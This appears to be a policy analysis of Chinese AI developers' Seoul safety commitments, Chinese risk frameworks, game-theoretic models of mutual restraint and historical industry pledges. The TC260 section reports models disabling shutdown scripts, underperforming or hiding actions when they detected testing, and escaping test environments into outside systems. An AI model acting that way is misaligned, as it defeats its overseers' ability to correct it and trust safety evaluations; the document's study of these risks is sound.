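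New official tests mostly keep the older priorities. In July 2026 an institute under the industry ministry began building a safety benchmark with six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it will cover 31 risks. The benchmark will include jailbreak attacks, which are relevant to any kind of misuse, but the six dimensions do not include a model's ability to cause mass harm.

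### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework to coincide with the Shanghai conference. The framework includes the thresholds that the AIIA commitments lack. They offered it as a model for developers to adopt.

The framework is close to what Seoul signatories promised to write. It sorts models into three tiers, separated by yellow and red lines. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one adds protections and oversight before going further. A red line marks unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead the developer to restrict further development or public release.

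Detailed thresholds cover cyber offence, biological threats and loss of control. A model crosses one biological red line if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents. The developer checks how close a model is to that line using existing tests such as WMDP-Bio, which measures hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which measures skill at biology research tasks. Neither test directly shows whether an amateur could produce a pathogen with the model's help, so the developer would still have to judge how a score relates to the red line.

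Before training, the developer estimates the model's capabilities from scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between a model's size, its training and its performance. The developer then assesses the finished model before release and keeps monitoring it afterwards. The Seoul text is less firm about testing before training.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also tried out the framework and published an analysis of the risks of various Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Elmgren and colleagues call this a significant step forward, but judge that Chinese work on such evaluations remains far less mature than American and British work.

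Concordia AI has continued to test models on its own monitoring platform. In August 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Only a model's developer or the state can act on such a result.

The Shanghai framework, which came out five months after the Seoul deadline, makes the three signatories' silence harder to excuse. It is a detailed Chinese template for any company that found American frameworks unsuitable or didn't know how to write its own. Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI could adopt it, change the thresholds to suit its own models and publish the result.

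### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260 published the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework is guidance for the whole industry, not the kind of safety framework described in the Seoul commitments.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is unusually direct about loss of control. The preface says AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve AI systems. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of that progress could escape human prediction and control. One of the framework's five governing principles is to keep AI under human control at all times. The framework also calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic risks.

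The framework gives examples that it attributes to industry reports. When told to shut down, some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. In some cases, models broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and entered real outside systems.

These examples matter for any system of thresholds, because a model that hides its abilities during a test can score below a red line it has actually crossed. TC260 notes that such behaviour creates new problems for the validity of safety evaluations. This applies as much to a company's own tests as to the state's.

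TC260 acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, but it also criticises closed models because their safety rules are hard for outsiders to audit. Beijing introduced new AI export controls in the autumn of 2026, but Concordia AI described them as "not the end of open weight".

None of this is mandatory. The law scholar Wen Yuheng, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the second version could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. This is a reasonable expectation because TC260 writes many of China's AI standards, but the February 2024 draft shows that concerns about severe risk can appear in an early text without becoming a required test.

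The framework also describes promoting AI innovation and development as the first task, even as it calls for equal attention to development and safety. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the second version introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The third version keeps those three factors. These grades help regulators match precautions to a use, whereas a Seoul threshold is meant to mark the point at which a developer should stop.

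### Do domestic duties make a published framework redundant?

A Chinese developer could fairly argue that China's domestic rules already serve the purpose of the Seoul commitments. It has to register its model, pass an assessment before release and report misuse. The regulator can keep a service off the market, which nobody can do under the Seoul commitments. American companies wrote their voluntary frameworks when no American law required one, so those frameworks filled a larger gap than they would have in China. The Seoul text also allows a company to share sensitive details with its home government instead of the public.

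This argument holds for harmful content, discrimination and privacy, where Chinese rules are stricter than anything in the Seoul commitments, but not for the severe risks the commitments were written to address. A model could pass all 31 checks and still be able to plan an attack on a power grid, because the required assessment does not test for that.

The GLM-5.3 delay was apparently the first that a Chinese developer had publicly justified on safety grounds, and it came three years after security assessments became compulsory. Regulators may have held back other models in private, but there is no public sign that the assessments had ever stopped a model for being too good at hacking.

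The rules also cover only services for the public, so they do not apply to a model that a company is still training or uses only internally. Open-weight models may face lighter requirements too. Researchers writing in *Science*, including some from DeepSeek and Alibaba, count exemptions for open-source AI among the pillars of Chinese regulation.

Chinese officials can read a registration file, but users abroad, rival developers and other governments can't learn from it at what point Zhipu would withhold a model. Much of the purpose of publishing a framework was to tell them. Even if a Chinese system covered every severe risk, it would not fulfil the promise to publish that information.

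### Making frameworks compulsory

The most developed proposal for closing the gap would use China's existing registration system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, by researchers at Tsinghua and other universities, recommends requiring developers to keep a safety framework among the documents they prepare for registration, and requiring their models to undergo tests for catastrophic risk alongside the current 31 checks.

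At a minimum, the framework would name several dangerous capabilities that the current model lacks and the safeguards the company would add if a later model had them. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe safeguards at fixed capability levels. They could also require developers to run Shanghai AI Laboratory's test suite on every new frontier model and report the results.

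The researchers fit this into China's existing approach to disasters, which consists of prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Safety frameworks would serve the first two phases. The researchers compare the tests to seismic monitoring, which gives early warning of earthquakes. The analogy is politically useful because officials have already put AI incidents on the same list as earthquakes. But a model's abilities are harder to measure than ground movement, particularly if the model behaves differently when tested.

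The proposal is practical because it needs no new agency and builds on a step that developers can't skip. It would also reach companies that did not sign at Seoul, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The researchers acknowledge that companies may under-report when they audit themselves, that government requirements can become rigid, and that frameworks work poorly against dangers nobody has foreseen.

The proposal would have a limited effect on openness. A company might not publish the framework it keeps for registration, so outsiders might still see nothing even if China adopted the whole proposal. Regulators could fix this by making publication a condition of registration, which would be a small burden for companies that had already written the document.

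China has no general AI law that could include such a duty, although the State Council has repeatedly indicated that legislation is being prepared. A technical standard may come sooner, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has already written the red lines it would need. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, now chairs a new group on AI safety standards. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

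## Whether a signature works as a first step between rivals

The promise to withhold a dangerous model appears only in the Seoul text, and nobody enforces it. A signature could still be useful as a first step if a rival responded and both sides then went further. Cold War researchers worked out when small concessions between enemies lead to larger ones, and when outsiders should believe them.

### Graduated reciprocation

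Charles Osgood, a University of Illinois psychologist, was looking for a way out of the nuclear arms race. In October 1961 he told Tocsin, a student disarmament group at Harvard, that each side answered every belligerent step with another. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports that this pattern gave him hope, because powers that copied each other's threats so quickly might also copy concessions. He suggested, for example, giving up some foreign bases. He insisted that people would misunderstand words until deeds clarified them.

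His strategy, graduated reciprocation, starts with one side acting alone instead of waiting for a treaty. According to the Belfer Center's summary, the first step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger that side's security, but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival responds in kind, the next step can be bigger. If it doesn't, the first side can undo its step without losing much.

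Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes the six rules from Osgood's 1962 book. The table applies them to the three Chinese signatures.

| Osgood's rule | The Chinese signatures |
|---|---|
| Take larger risks only as the rival reciprocates | No planned series of steps followed |
| Vary the steps across different fields | All the promises concern frontier models |
| Choose steps the rival cannot predict | Two governments organised the pledge and set the deadline |
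| Be sincere, because rivals will notice if you aren't | Unclear, since none of the three had published a framework by December 2025 |
| Announce each step in advance and invite a response | Public, but with no invitation to a particular rival |
| Continue for a considerable time, whatever the rival does | Zhipu has kept answering safety surveys, but its framework is still missing |

Osgood's rules fit the Seoul signing poorly, partly because sixteen companies signed together and nobody went first. The rules apply better to what each company did afterwards, when it could have published its thresholds and challenged a rival to match them.

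The usual evidence that the strategy works is from 1963. President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days later. The two governments soon agreed on a hotline and then on a treaty banning atmospheric tests. The exchange had stalled by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that this was because the Soviets had begun offering initiatives of their own and Washington feared losing control of the process.

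The test ban treaty is only one case, and it came months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. The concessions were also mild, since the treaty still allowed underground tests. Bidgood cites an objection by the scholar Nicholas Wheeler that matters more for AI, which is that the strategy does not ensure that a rival who was trustworthy when the stakes were small will remain so when they are large and cheating is more tempting. A company that publishes a safety framework on time may still release a dangerous model when its share price depends on the release.

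### When a signature is informative

A costly signal is an act that shows intent because its drawbacks would deter a party without that intent. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by taking an expensive step at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Or a leader can tie hands by making a public promise, which does the leader no harm unless they break it and an angry domestic audience punishes them. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands.

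CSET classes public commitments to test AI models as a way of "tying hands," and the Seoul signatures are such commitments. Signing required almost nothing of companies at the time, so the signatures' value as signals depends on what a company would lose by ignoring its commitments.

Suppose that signing brings any company a benefit *B* in reputation. The signature is informative if

cost to a sincere signer ≤ *B* < cost to an insincere signer

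Suppose *B* is worth 5. A sincere company already tests its models carefully, so it loses only 1 by keeping the promise. An insincere company would lose 8, because it would have to delay releases it had meant to rush. Only the sincere company signs, so outsiders can tell the two apart. But if the insincere company can sign and then ignore the promise, it loses almost nothing, so both companies sign and outsiders can't tell which one is sincere.

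Most real signals are somewhere in between. An observer might start by assuming that half of developers are sincere. If nine in ten sincere developers sign, but only three in ten insincere ones do, a signature should raise the observer's estimate of the chance that the signer is sincere from 50% to 75%. If every developer signs, the estimate stays at 50%.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that convincing a rival of good intentions is harder than convincing it of a willingness to fight. Yoder writes about states, but several of the reasons also apply to companies. A weak party may cooperate because it has little choice, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do once it is strong. In May 2024 Zhipu gave up very little by promising not to release models more dangerous than any it could build. The same promise was much more demanding by August 2026,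 when Zhipu had a model that was unusually good at hacking.

Yoder also points out that the side receiving a friendly act often can't tell which goal is behind it. A Chinese start-up might sign because it fears dangerous models or because it wants foreign customers.

### Why most large Chinese developers did not sign

Singer reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, having realised that the pledge would be much weaker without them. Only Zhipu accepted. Singer does not name the companies that declined, but argues that lack of interest may not have been the reason.

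Politics was one likely obstacle to Chinese companies signing. Singer observes that ideas about governing technology gain legitimacy in China when they have Chinese roots, and that the Chinese government often launches its own version before joining a foreign one. It announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. China had no counterpart to the Seoul text in May 2024, so a company that signed would have been acting before its government had.

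In December 2024, the domestic AIIA commitments provided much of the political cover that Chinese companies had lacked. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list by the Paris summit, but Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek did not, even though all three had just signed the AIIA commitments. This suggests that a lack of political cover was not their main reason for staying out. They may have disliked the Seoul promise to withhold a model, which the AIIA text leaves out, or seen little to gain from signing. Alibaba and Tencent were already well known abroad, and DeepSeek became so without signing at Seoul.

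Zhipu had more to gain. It was a five-year-old company that ranked third in China's market for selling language models to businesses, according to Singer. Signing put it beside OpenAI and Google on a list of frontier developers, and the British government drew attention to its presence. Such recognition helps a company looking for customers and investors abroad. In return, Zhipu had to produce one document within nine months, with no penalty for failing to do so. MiniMax, whose chat app Talkie had users in Britain and elsewhere, also had reason to want a good reputation with foreign regulators.

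The three companies may have been sincere, but an insincere company in their position would probably have signed too, so the signatures alone should change an observer's opinion only slightly. The refusals are also hard to interpret. Signing required little money but may have carried political risks, and those risks had little to do with how much a company cared about safety.

### After the Entity List decision

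Eight months after Zhipu signed, the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. The department accused Zhipu of advancing China's military modernisation through its AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

Signing at Seoul didn't answer that accusation, because the commitments contain no promise about military work and a developer could keep all of them while supplying an army. So the listing doesn't show that Washington had considered Zhipu's pledge and found it worthless. But graduated reciprocation depends on how each side interprets the other's moves. Before the first deadline, the United States had imposed a trade restriction on Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, and a Chinese executive could reasonably conclude that signing had earned no goodwill in Washington.

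The cases of MiniMax and 01.AI suggest that the listing does not explain why Zhipu has no published framework. The January 2025 decision did not target either company, and neither published a framework. It also did not deter them from signing, if they agreed to the commitments at about the time their names appeared, three weeks after the decision. Zhipu itself continued to take part in foreign discussions of safety. It answered the Future of Life Institute's surveys in 2025 and 2026, and its chief executive signed an international statement on superintelligence.

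### A game with two developers

Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back a risky model or press ahead with it. The first number is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A presses ahead** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 4 by pressing ahead and 3 by holding back. If B presses ahead, A gets 2 by pressing ahead and 1 by holding back. Pressing ahead is better for A by 1 point in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both press ahead and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

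If both rivals sign a promise to hold back, with no penalty for breaking it, the numbers in the table stay the same, so the best choice does too.

Suppose instead that a signatory who presses ahead incurs a penalty *p*. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 − *p* by pressing ahead. If B presses ahead, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 − *p* by pressing ahead. Holding back is better for A in both cases when *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, pressing ahead brings A 2.5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 0.5 instead of 1 if B presses ahead.

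The penalty has to be larger if outsiders might miss the violation, and it has to exceed 2 if they catch only half of all violations. Real penalties are small by comparison. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to come under the law.

A binding promise is also dangerous to make alone. If only A is bound, A holds back, B presses ahead, and A gets a payoff of 1. It is safer for the promise to take effect only when both have signed. A then gets 3 if B signs and 2 if B refuses, so signing never leaves A worse off. The Seoul commitments have no such condition, and each company's promise stands whether or not its rivals make or keep theirs.

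Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find a similar condition for governments. In their model, the United States promises not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, and the promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. They also find that a large enough penalty makes aggressive and restrained governments behave alike, so a rival who sees the promise kept still can't tell which kind it faces. For most safety purposes that is fine, because what matters is that a developer withholds a dangerous model, even if it does so only for fear of a fine.

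#### When the developers meet again

Future dealings can deter cheating in place of a fine. Suppose each developer holds back for as long as the other does, and presses ahead for good once the other cheats. A developer that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round. If the race has at least an even chance of continuing after each round, the expected losses are at least as large as the gain, so the developer has no incentive to cheat.

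Osgood's strategy could work in this part of the game. Starting from 2 points each, a developer that holds back for one round loses a point, but it gains a point in every later round if the rival joins in. For this to work, each side has to be able to see what the other did, which is hard with a model that a company never releases. The strategy also needs enough later rounds, and a developer that expects its next model to win the race has little reason to care about them. Patell and Guest raise the same problem about states, which may stop caring about their reputations once they have overwhelming power.

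A signature could also help if one of the numbers is wrong. Suppose A is worried enough about accidents that pressing ahead alone is worth only 2.5 to it. A now prefers to hold back if B holds back, but still prefers to press ahead if B presses ahead. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is at least two-thirds. If A was 60% confident of that before B signed, B's signature could be enough to change A's decision, but only if it is believable and not one that any company would give.

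### Published models of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a longer version of this game. Two companies race over many rounds towards a large prize. A company that takes safety precautions pays for them in each round and moves at speed 1. A company that skips them avoids this cost and moves faster (1.5 in the main example), but risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

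At that speed, the companies face a dilemma when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Safe development is better for the group, but unsafe companies tend to win. Above 78%, companies do better by being careful anyway, and below 33%, taking the risk is better for everyone in the model.

The researchers then let companies promise each other to develop safely. The promise counts only if both make it, and a company that breaks it is slowed down as punishment. A company that refuses to promise is free to take risks. In the simulations, 100 companies copy whichever strategies are doing best:

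- promise, keep the promise and punish cheats
- promise and keep it, but leave the punishing to others
- promise and cheat
- refuse to promise, but develop safely
- refuse to promise and develop unsafely

In the model, companies that openly refuse to promise do best when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, the most successful companies keep their promises and punish cheats. At high risk, companies develop safely without any promise. Compared with punishment alone, allowing promises reduces unsafe development across much of the dilemma range. It also leaves companies free to take risks where doing so is harmless in the model.

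The results depend on effective punishment. In one setting, the punisher reduces its own speed by 0.3 to reduce the cheat's by 1.0, which leaves the cheat at half the speed of a safe company. When the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat, companies that promise and cheat can survive. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing, but weaker when the penalty only cancels the cheat's extra speed.

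This model therefore suggests that companies would sign at Seoul and then not deliver, since there is no punishment for failing to do so. The model is also unusually favourable to promises because it assumes that partners can see who cheated and that a disaster hurts only the company that caused it. A real disaster could hurt people who had no part in the race, so the model's conclusion that low-risk racing is good for everyone shouldn't be applied to severe AI risks.

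*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested similar races with human participants and found that their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and who was ahead. Those who fell behind were more inclined to take risks. If companies behave the same way, the Chinese signatories are the most tempted to cut corners, because they have usually been behind. But the experiment also suggests that visible restraint by a leader could influence them.

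### American promises to pause become conditional

The leading American companies' promises grew weaker after 2024. They should have grown stronger if the Seoul signatures had started a cycle of reciprocation. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near a danger threshold. According to Axios, the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

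The retreat is easy to understand in terms of the two-developer game, where a company that promises to stop regardless of its rival offers to take 1 point while the rival takes 4. Anthropic rejects that deal when it argues that some promises make sense only if others match them, and OpenAI's clause about rivals without comparable safeguards has much the same effect.

A conditional promise can be a good one. "We will stop if you stop" is close to the two-sided commitment that worked well in the model by Han and colleagues. But the rival has to know what it is being asked to do, and someone has to check whether it has done it. A company that reserves the right to relax its safeguards when a competitor is careless makes no such offer. If it has several competitors, it can usually find a careless one and use that to justify relaxing its safeguards.

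The missing Chinese frameworks probably played only a small part in this. The American companies competed most closely with one another, and most of them had published frameworks.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than any pause clause, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Elon Musk agreed within hours, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would take similar steps.

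The essay also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). In Osgood's terms, the essay combined a concession, that American companies would slow down, with a threat, that China would be made to slow down even more.

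Two days later, shortly before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, China's foreign ministry responded to the threat by calling Amodei's warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by the state newspaper Global Times, concluded that the executives' real aim was to preserve their market dominance. It pointed out that the same companies were still adding computing power and preparing new models. A state newspaper has its own reasons to say so, but Osgood expected the same objection when words came before deeds.

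American politicians were no more receptive. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China.

Amodei did follow up with action, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was closer to graduated reciprocation than anything the company had signed, because it was public, limited and reversible. But it may have been too small to impress anyone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

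The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), notes that Amodei mentions international coordination only sparingly and still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. A pause would be a far more convincing signal than a six-week delay, but it would break Osgood's rule about starting with small risks, and time lost in a close race is hard to recover.

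#### What Chinese companies have said

The Chinese replies to these calls came from officials, state media and government advisers. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. No public reply from Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI is known.

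The closest thing to a company position is a July 2026 memo, written before Amodei's essay, in which Zhipu's founder Tang Jie wrote that frontier AI should stay widely accessible and that security comes from broad participation and oversight, not from technological barriers. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, adds that Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. A month after the memo, Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks, although Tang's view leaves little room for withholding a model's weights.

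That delay is the best candidate for a Chinese first step. Zhipu announced it in advance, gave a safety reason and accepted a small commercial cost. But an insincere company might have done the same, because saying a model is too good at hacking to release immediately is also good advertising. There is no sign that Zhipu invited other developers to match the delay, or that any of them saw it as an offer to cooperate.

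A trailing company may also have less to gain from mutual restraint than the game assumes. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. If mutual restraint is worth only 1.5 points to the trailing developer and racing is worth 2, it does better by racing and won't sign a binding promise, even if the leader would reliably keep its side. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development, which would make racing worth less, and give up the throttling in exchange for a mutual slowdown. The alternative is to offer the trailing side something that makes restraint more valuable.

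### The superintelligence statement

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that is much more demanding than the Seoul text. It proposes a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work, until there is strong public support and scientific agreement on safety.

It was an awkward position for someone about to take an AI developer public, so the signature is some evidence of real concern.

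The signature is still a weak signal about what Zhipu will do. The statement is a call for a rule that would bind everyone, and even a purely selfish company in the two-developer game prefers such a rule, because it raises each developer's score from 2 points to 3. A company behind the leaders might like it even more, since a ban would stop the leaders first. Zhang also gave up nothing in the meantime. Nine months later, Tang told staff that research on artificial general intelligence would come before short-term income. The two positions are compatible, because artificial general intelligence need not be superintelligence, but the statement evidently didn't slow the company down.

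### Whether a cheap pledge helps

On one view, even a promise that is easy to make gives outsiders a standard that they can enforce gradually through embarrassment. British lawmakers could accuse Google of breaking its word over Gemini 2.5 Pro because they could quote the text it had signed. The Future of Life Institute asks Zhipu about its safety framework because Zhipu promised one, and the company eventually had to answer that it had not published any. DeepSeek made no such promise at Seoul, so critics can say only that it ought to have a framework.

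But the embarrassment has to matter to the company. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Chinese customers and investors seem at least as unlikely to punish Zhipu over a promise announced by Britain and South Korea. Zhipu's market value rose enormously in the first half of 2026 while its framework was missing. Pressure from abroad is more promising, because Zhipu and MiniMax both want foreign users. So far, though, it has mostly consisted of low grades and unanswered questions from reporters.

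A company that signs and doesn't keep its promise can also end up less trusted than if it had never signed. Suppose again that an observer thinks half of all signatories are sincere, and expects 80% of the sincere ones to publish a framework but only 30% of the others. If a signatory publishes nothing, the observer's estimate of the chance that it is sincere should fall from 50% to about 22%. The numbers are invented, but silence lowers the estimate whenever sincere companies are more likely to publish. The drop should be smaller for Chinese companies if even sincere ones tend to report to regulators instead of the public.

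If American developers conclude from Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI that a Chinese signature predicts little, they will be less likely to believe the next Chinese company that signs, even if it intends to keep its commitments. Chinese developers can draw the same conclusion about American signatures from the four American companies that weakened their pledges to pause.

The signatures have probably done a little more good than harm, because without them no one could say precisely what Zhipu has failed to do. But they have not worked as a first step in Osgood's sense, since they have not led either side to take a larger one.

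Zhipu could still change that. It says it already has an internal safety plan and a threshold for unacceptable risk. It could publish the threshold before its next open-weight release, report how the model did against it, and invite a named American rival to publish the same results for its own next model. Zhipu would lose very little by doing this if the threshold exists, but otherwise it would have to invent one and then publicly explain its next release against it.

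## Whether company pledges can come before agreements between governments

The Seoul signatures did not start a cycle of concessions between companies, but they could still help governments agree to limit what they or their companies develop or deploy. Companies would try out a rule first, and states would later make it binding.

Companies supported limits on chemical weapons and on the gases that damage the ozone layer before governments agreed on them, but governments were already negotiating or threatening to regulate by then. American and Chinese AI companies signed the same text in May 2024. Two and a half years later, their governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit any model.

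### Four ways a pledge could help

A company pledge could give governments shared definitions. Negotiators can't limit dangerous models until they agree which models are dangerous, and a company that has applied a threshold for danger for a year knows whether it works. If this were happening, American and Chinese officials would be using the same threshold, traceable to a company's framework. The Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds, so governments got a shared vocabulary from it but no common standard. Some of that vocabulary has since entered American and European rules and China's AIIA commitments, though the AIIA commitments leave out the thresholds.

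A pledge could show that companies can afford a measure. This would require a company to withhold a model, publish what this cost and keep its customers, and officials to then cite its example. Signatories have shown that writing a framework costs little, but withholding a model is expensive, and there is little experience of it beyond Zhipu's two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights and Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model.

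A company that has accepted a burdensome rule also has a reason to want its rivals bound by it. If signatories act on that reason, they would lobby more than companies that never signed for binding rules that cover foreign competitors. Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower development, and Zhipu's has called for a ban on superintelligence. Both did so more than a year after Seoul, and neither appeal is known to have resulted from the commitments. Anthropic's also came with a request for tighter chip controls on China, which would hold a rival back without any agreement.

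Finally, officials who are short of time may **adopt an existing text** by repeating or endorsing the commitments in their own document. The closest case is the Seoul Declaration, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the European Union "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments", but they "welcome" the OECD's AI principles and their own plan to cooperate on safety science. In diplomatic language, noting a text means acknowledging it without endorsing it, so even the governments that had arranged the pledge did not adopt it.

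### Chemical manufacturers and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The American chemical industry helped keep the United States out of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Chemical companies and the army's Chemical Warfare Service lobbied against the treaty, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

Governments had been working on a complete ban on chemical weapons for years before companies jointly supported one. A working group in Geneva took up the subject in 1980, and Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft in April 1984. Many ingredients of nerve agents also have civilian uses, so negotiators needed the industry's help to find a way to inspect ordinary factories. In September 1989, industry representatives met officials from more than sixty countries in Canberra and declared their support for a ban. Negotiators finished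 the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and it took effect on 29 April 1997.

Companies probably did influence the details of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their experts advised on the lists of controlled chemicals, and governments held trial inspections at working plants to find out whether inspectors could do their job without learning trade secrets. Companies can help governments reach an agreement in this way, by helping to test a measure before states have to commit to it.

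The industry's support also mattered in Washington, where many Republican senators opposed the treaty. The Chemical Manufacturers Association backed it and estimated that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, because members restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect, and China ratified it the same week.

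The chemical companies made an existing negotiation easier to finish. They also gave up very little, since chemical weapons were not a significant part of their business, whereas an AI developer that withholds its most capable model gives up its main product.

### CFC producers and the Montreal Protocol

The ozone case is closer to the Seoul commitments because it began with a company promising to stop if a danger proved real. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress that year it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they threatened health. It repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975.

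DuPont had set a threshold without saying what evidence would meet it, and DuPont itself would decide when it was met. For more than a decade it decided that the evidence fell short. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. When American regulators proposed further limits in 1980, producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose them. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes soon afterwards, as regulation became less likely.

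| Date | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Congress holds hearings on CFCs | DuPont promises to stop production if the evidence is credible |
| 1978 | The United States bans most CFC spray cans | |
| 1980 | American regulators propose further limits | The industry organises against them |
| March 1985 | States sign the Vienna Convention, with no limits on CFCs | |
| September 1986 | | The American industry accepts international limits on growth |
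| September 1987 | States sign the Montreal Protocol, which halves CFC use by the late 1990s | |
| March 1988 | The Senate approves the protocol | DuPont announces that it will phase out CFCs |
| June 1990 | States agree to end CFC production by 2000 | |

The industry changed its position in 1986, about three months before detailed talks on the protocol began, so in one sense companies moved before the treaty. But by then British scientists had discovered the ozone hole, and an environmental group's lawsuit had made new American regulation likely. If the United States had acted alone, American producers would have faced costs that European producers avoided. An international limit was better for the American producers, and it would also create a market for the substitutes they could sell.

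This is the clearest example of companies wanting their rivals bound too. The threat of domestic law, not the 1975 pledge, caused it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* that some Europeans suspected that American companies had substitutes ready and wanted to profit from a ban. Chinese state media now suspect American AI companies of a similar motive.

DuPont's old promise eventually proved useful. In early 1988 three senators quoted it when they asked the company to stop making CFCs. DuPont refused on 4 March. Eleven days later a panel of scientists led by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over much of the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. The decision by DuPont, the largest producer, made it easier for states to agree on a full phase-out two years later.

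A vague company promise can therefore become important thirteen years after it was made, if outsiders remember it and a trusted scientific body can say that its condition has been met. The Seoul commitments are such a promise, but no body has a comparable role in deciding whether an AI model has crossed a threshold.

### DNA-synthesis companies and the screening of orders

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly sell someone the parts of a dangerous virus. To prevent this, they compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Two industry groups published screening rules in November 2009. The larger, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, estimated that its members had about 80% of the world's capacity. The American health department published draft guidance the same month and a final version in October 2010.

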